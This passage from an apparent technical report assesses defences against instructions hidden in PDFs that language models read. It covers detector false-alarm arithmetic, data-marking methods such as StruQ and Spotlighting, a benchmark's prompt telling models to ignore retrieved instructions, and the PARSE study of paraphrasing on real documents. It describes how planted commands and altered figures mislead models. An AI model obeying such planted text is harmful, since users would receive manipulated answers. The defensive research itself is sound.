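| Liu and Ming's scanner, strong font findings | 4,722 academic papers | 6.8% | 681 |

The rates cannot be used to rank the tools by quality, because the tools check different files for different things. PhantomLint raises few alarms partly because it checks only for passages that resemble entries on its list.

How useful an alarm is also depends on how rare the attacks are. Let s be the share of files with a hidden instruction, r the share of those that the detector finds, and f the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged file really has a hidden instruction is:

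r × s ÷ (r × s + f × (1 − s))

Suppose a company indexes 10,000 PDFs a month and ten contain hidden instructions. If the hybrid detector performed as it did in the CrackedPDFs test, it would probably find all ten but also flag about 400 harmless files, so only one flagged file in 41 would contain an attack. In the test, 93% of flagged files contained one, because a third of the test files were altered.

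Checking the 410 flagged files by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 34 hours a month. Reading them as images instead would take less than an hour and a half at Li's 12 seconds per document, though long PDFs would take longer. A fast scanner with many false alarms can therefore still be useful if a slower automatic check follows each alarm. Staff would then need to review only the files in which the image and the extracted text differed on something important.

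### Telling the model that a document is data

Some defences leave the extracted text alone and try to stop the model from obeying it. Li cites StruQ (2025), which separates instructions from data in the prompt, and Spotlighting (2024), which marks text from outside sources so that the model can recognise it. The *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* benchmark includes a simpler defence, a prompt telling the model not to accept new instructions from retrieved passages.

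Methods that mark documents as data take little computing power compared with reading page images, but they still depend on the model to respect the marking. Newer models may be better at this, as GPT-5.2 was in the 2026 IntraGuard tests, although those tests did not isolate the effect of the marking.

Results on artificial documents can also be misleading. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) tested defences on 122 tasks with real company filings, government rules, medical abstracts and other professional documents. Paraphrasing, which rewrites a document before the model receives it so that a planted command may no longer work, had been the strongest defence on artificial benchmarks. On the real documents, it did not significantly reduce successful attacks, and it lowered the model's score on its actual work from 91.8% to 82.8%, or 11 fewer tasks.

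Pai attributes the gap between artificial and real documents partly to the official language in real ones. Regulations and contracts are full of legitimate commands, so a planted one stands out less. The study was small enough that it could have missed a modest benefit, and a language model wrote the planted instructions, which nobody checked. The study did not test StruQ or Spotlighting, but its results are a good reason to test any such defence on a company's own documents.

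Pai's alternative, PARSE, estimates how likely each sentence is to be an injected instruction. It extracts the document's facts before rewriting anything, then checks that the rewritten text still contains them. This check matters for a document such as a price list, where rewriting could change a number. To reduce processing, PARSE sends 59% of documents through a lighter process and reserves the full one for higher-risk documents.

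None of these methods can catch a false figure that comes without an instruction. Marking the price list as data is meant to stop the model from obeying it, but the model still has to use its prices. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* also has a mode that limits answers to quoted passages with citations. That could reduce invented answers, but if the extractor returned €90 instead of €40, the model could quote €90 exactly and cite the right document.

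An instruction defence also cannot restore a missing footer or put the words on a slide back in order. These errors need a better extractor, a comparison of the extracted text with the page, or the completeness checks that reveal missing text. Comparing the text with the page would not catch a false price that the supplier had printed visibly. The company would have to check that price against another source, such as the signed order.
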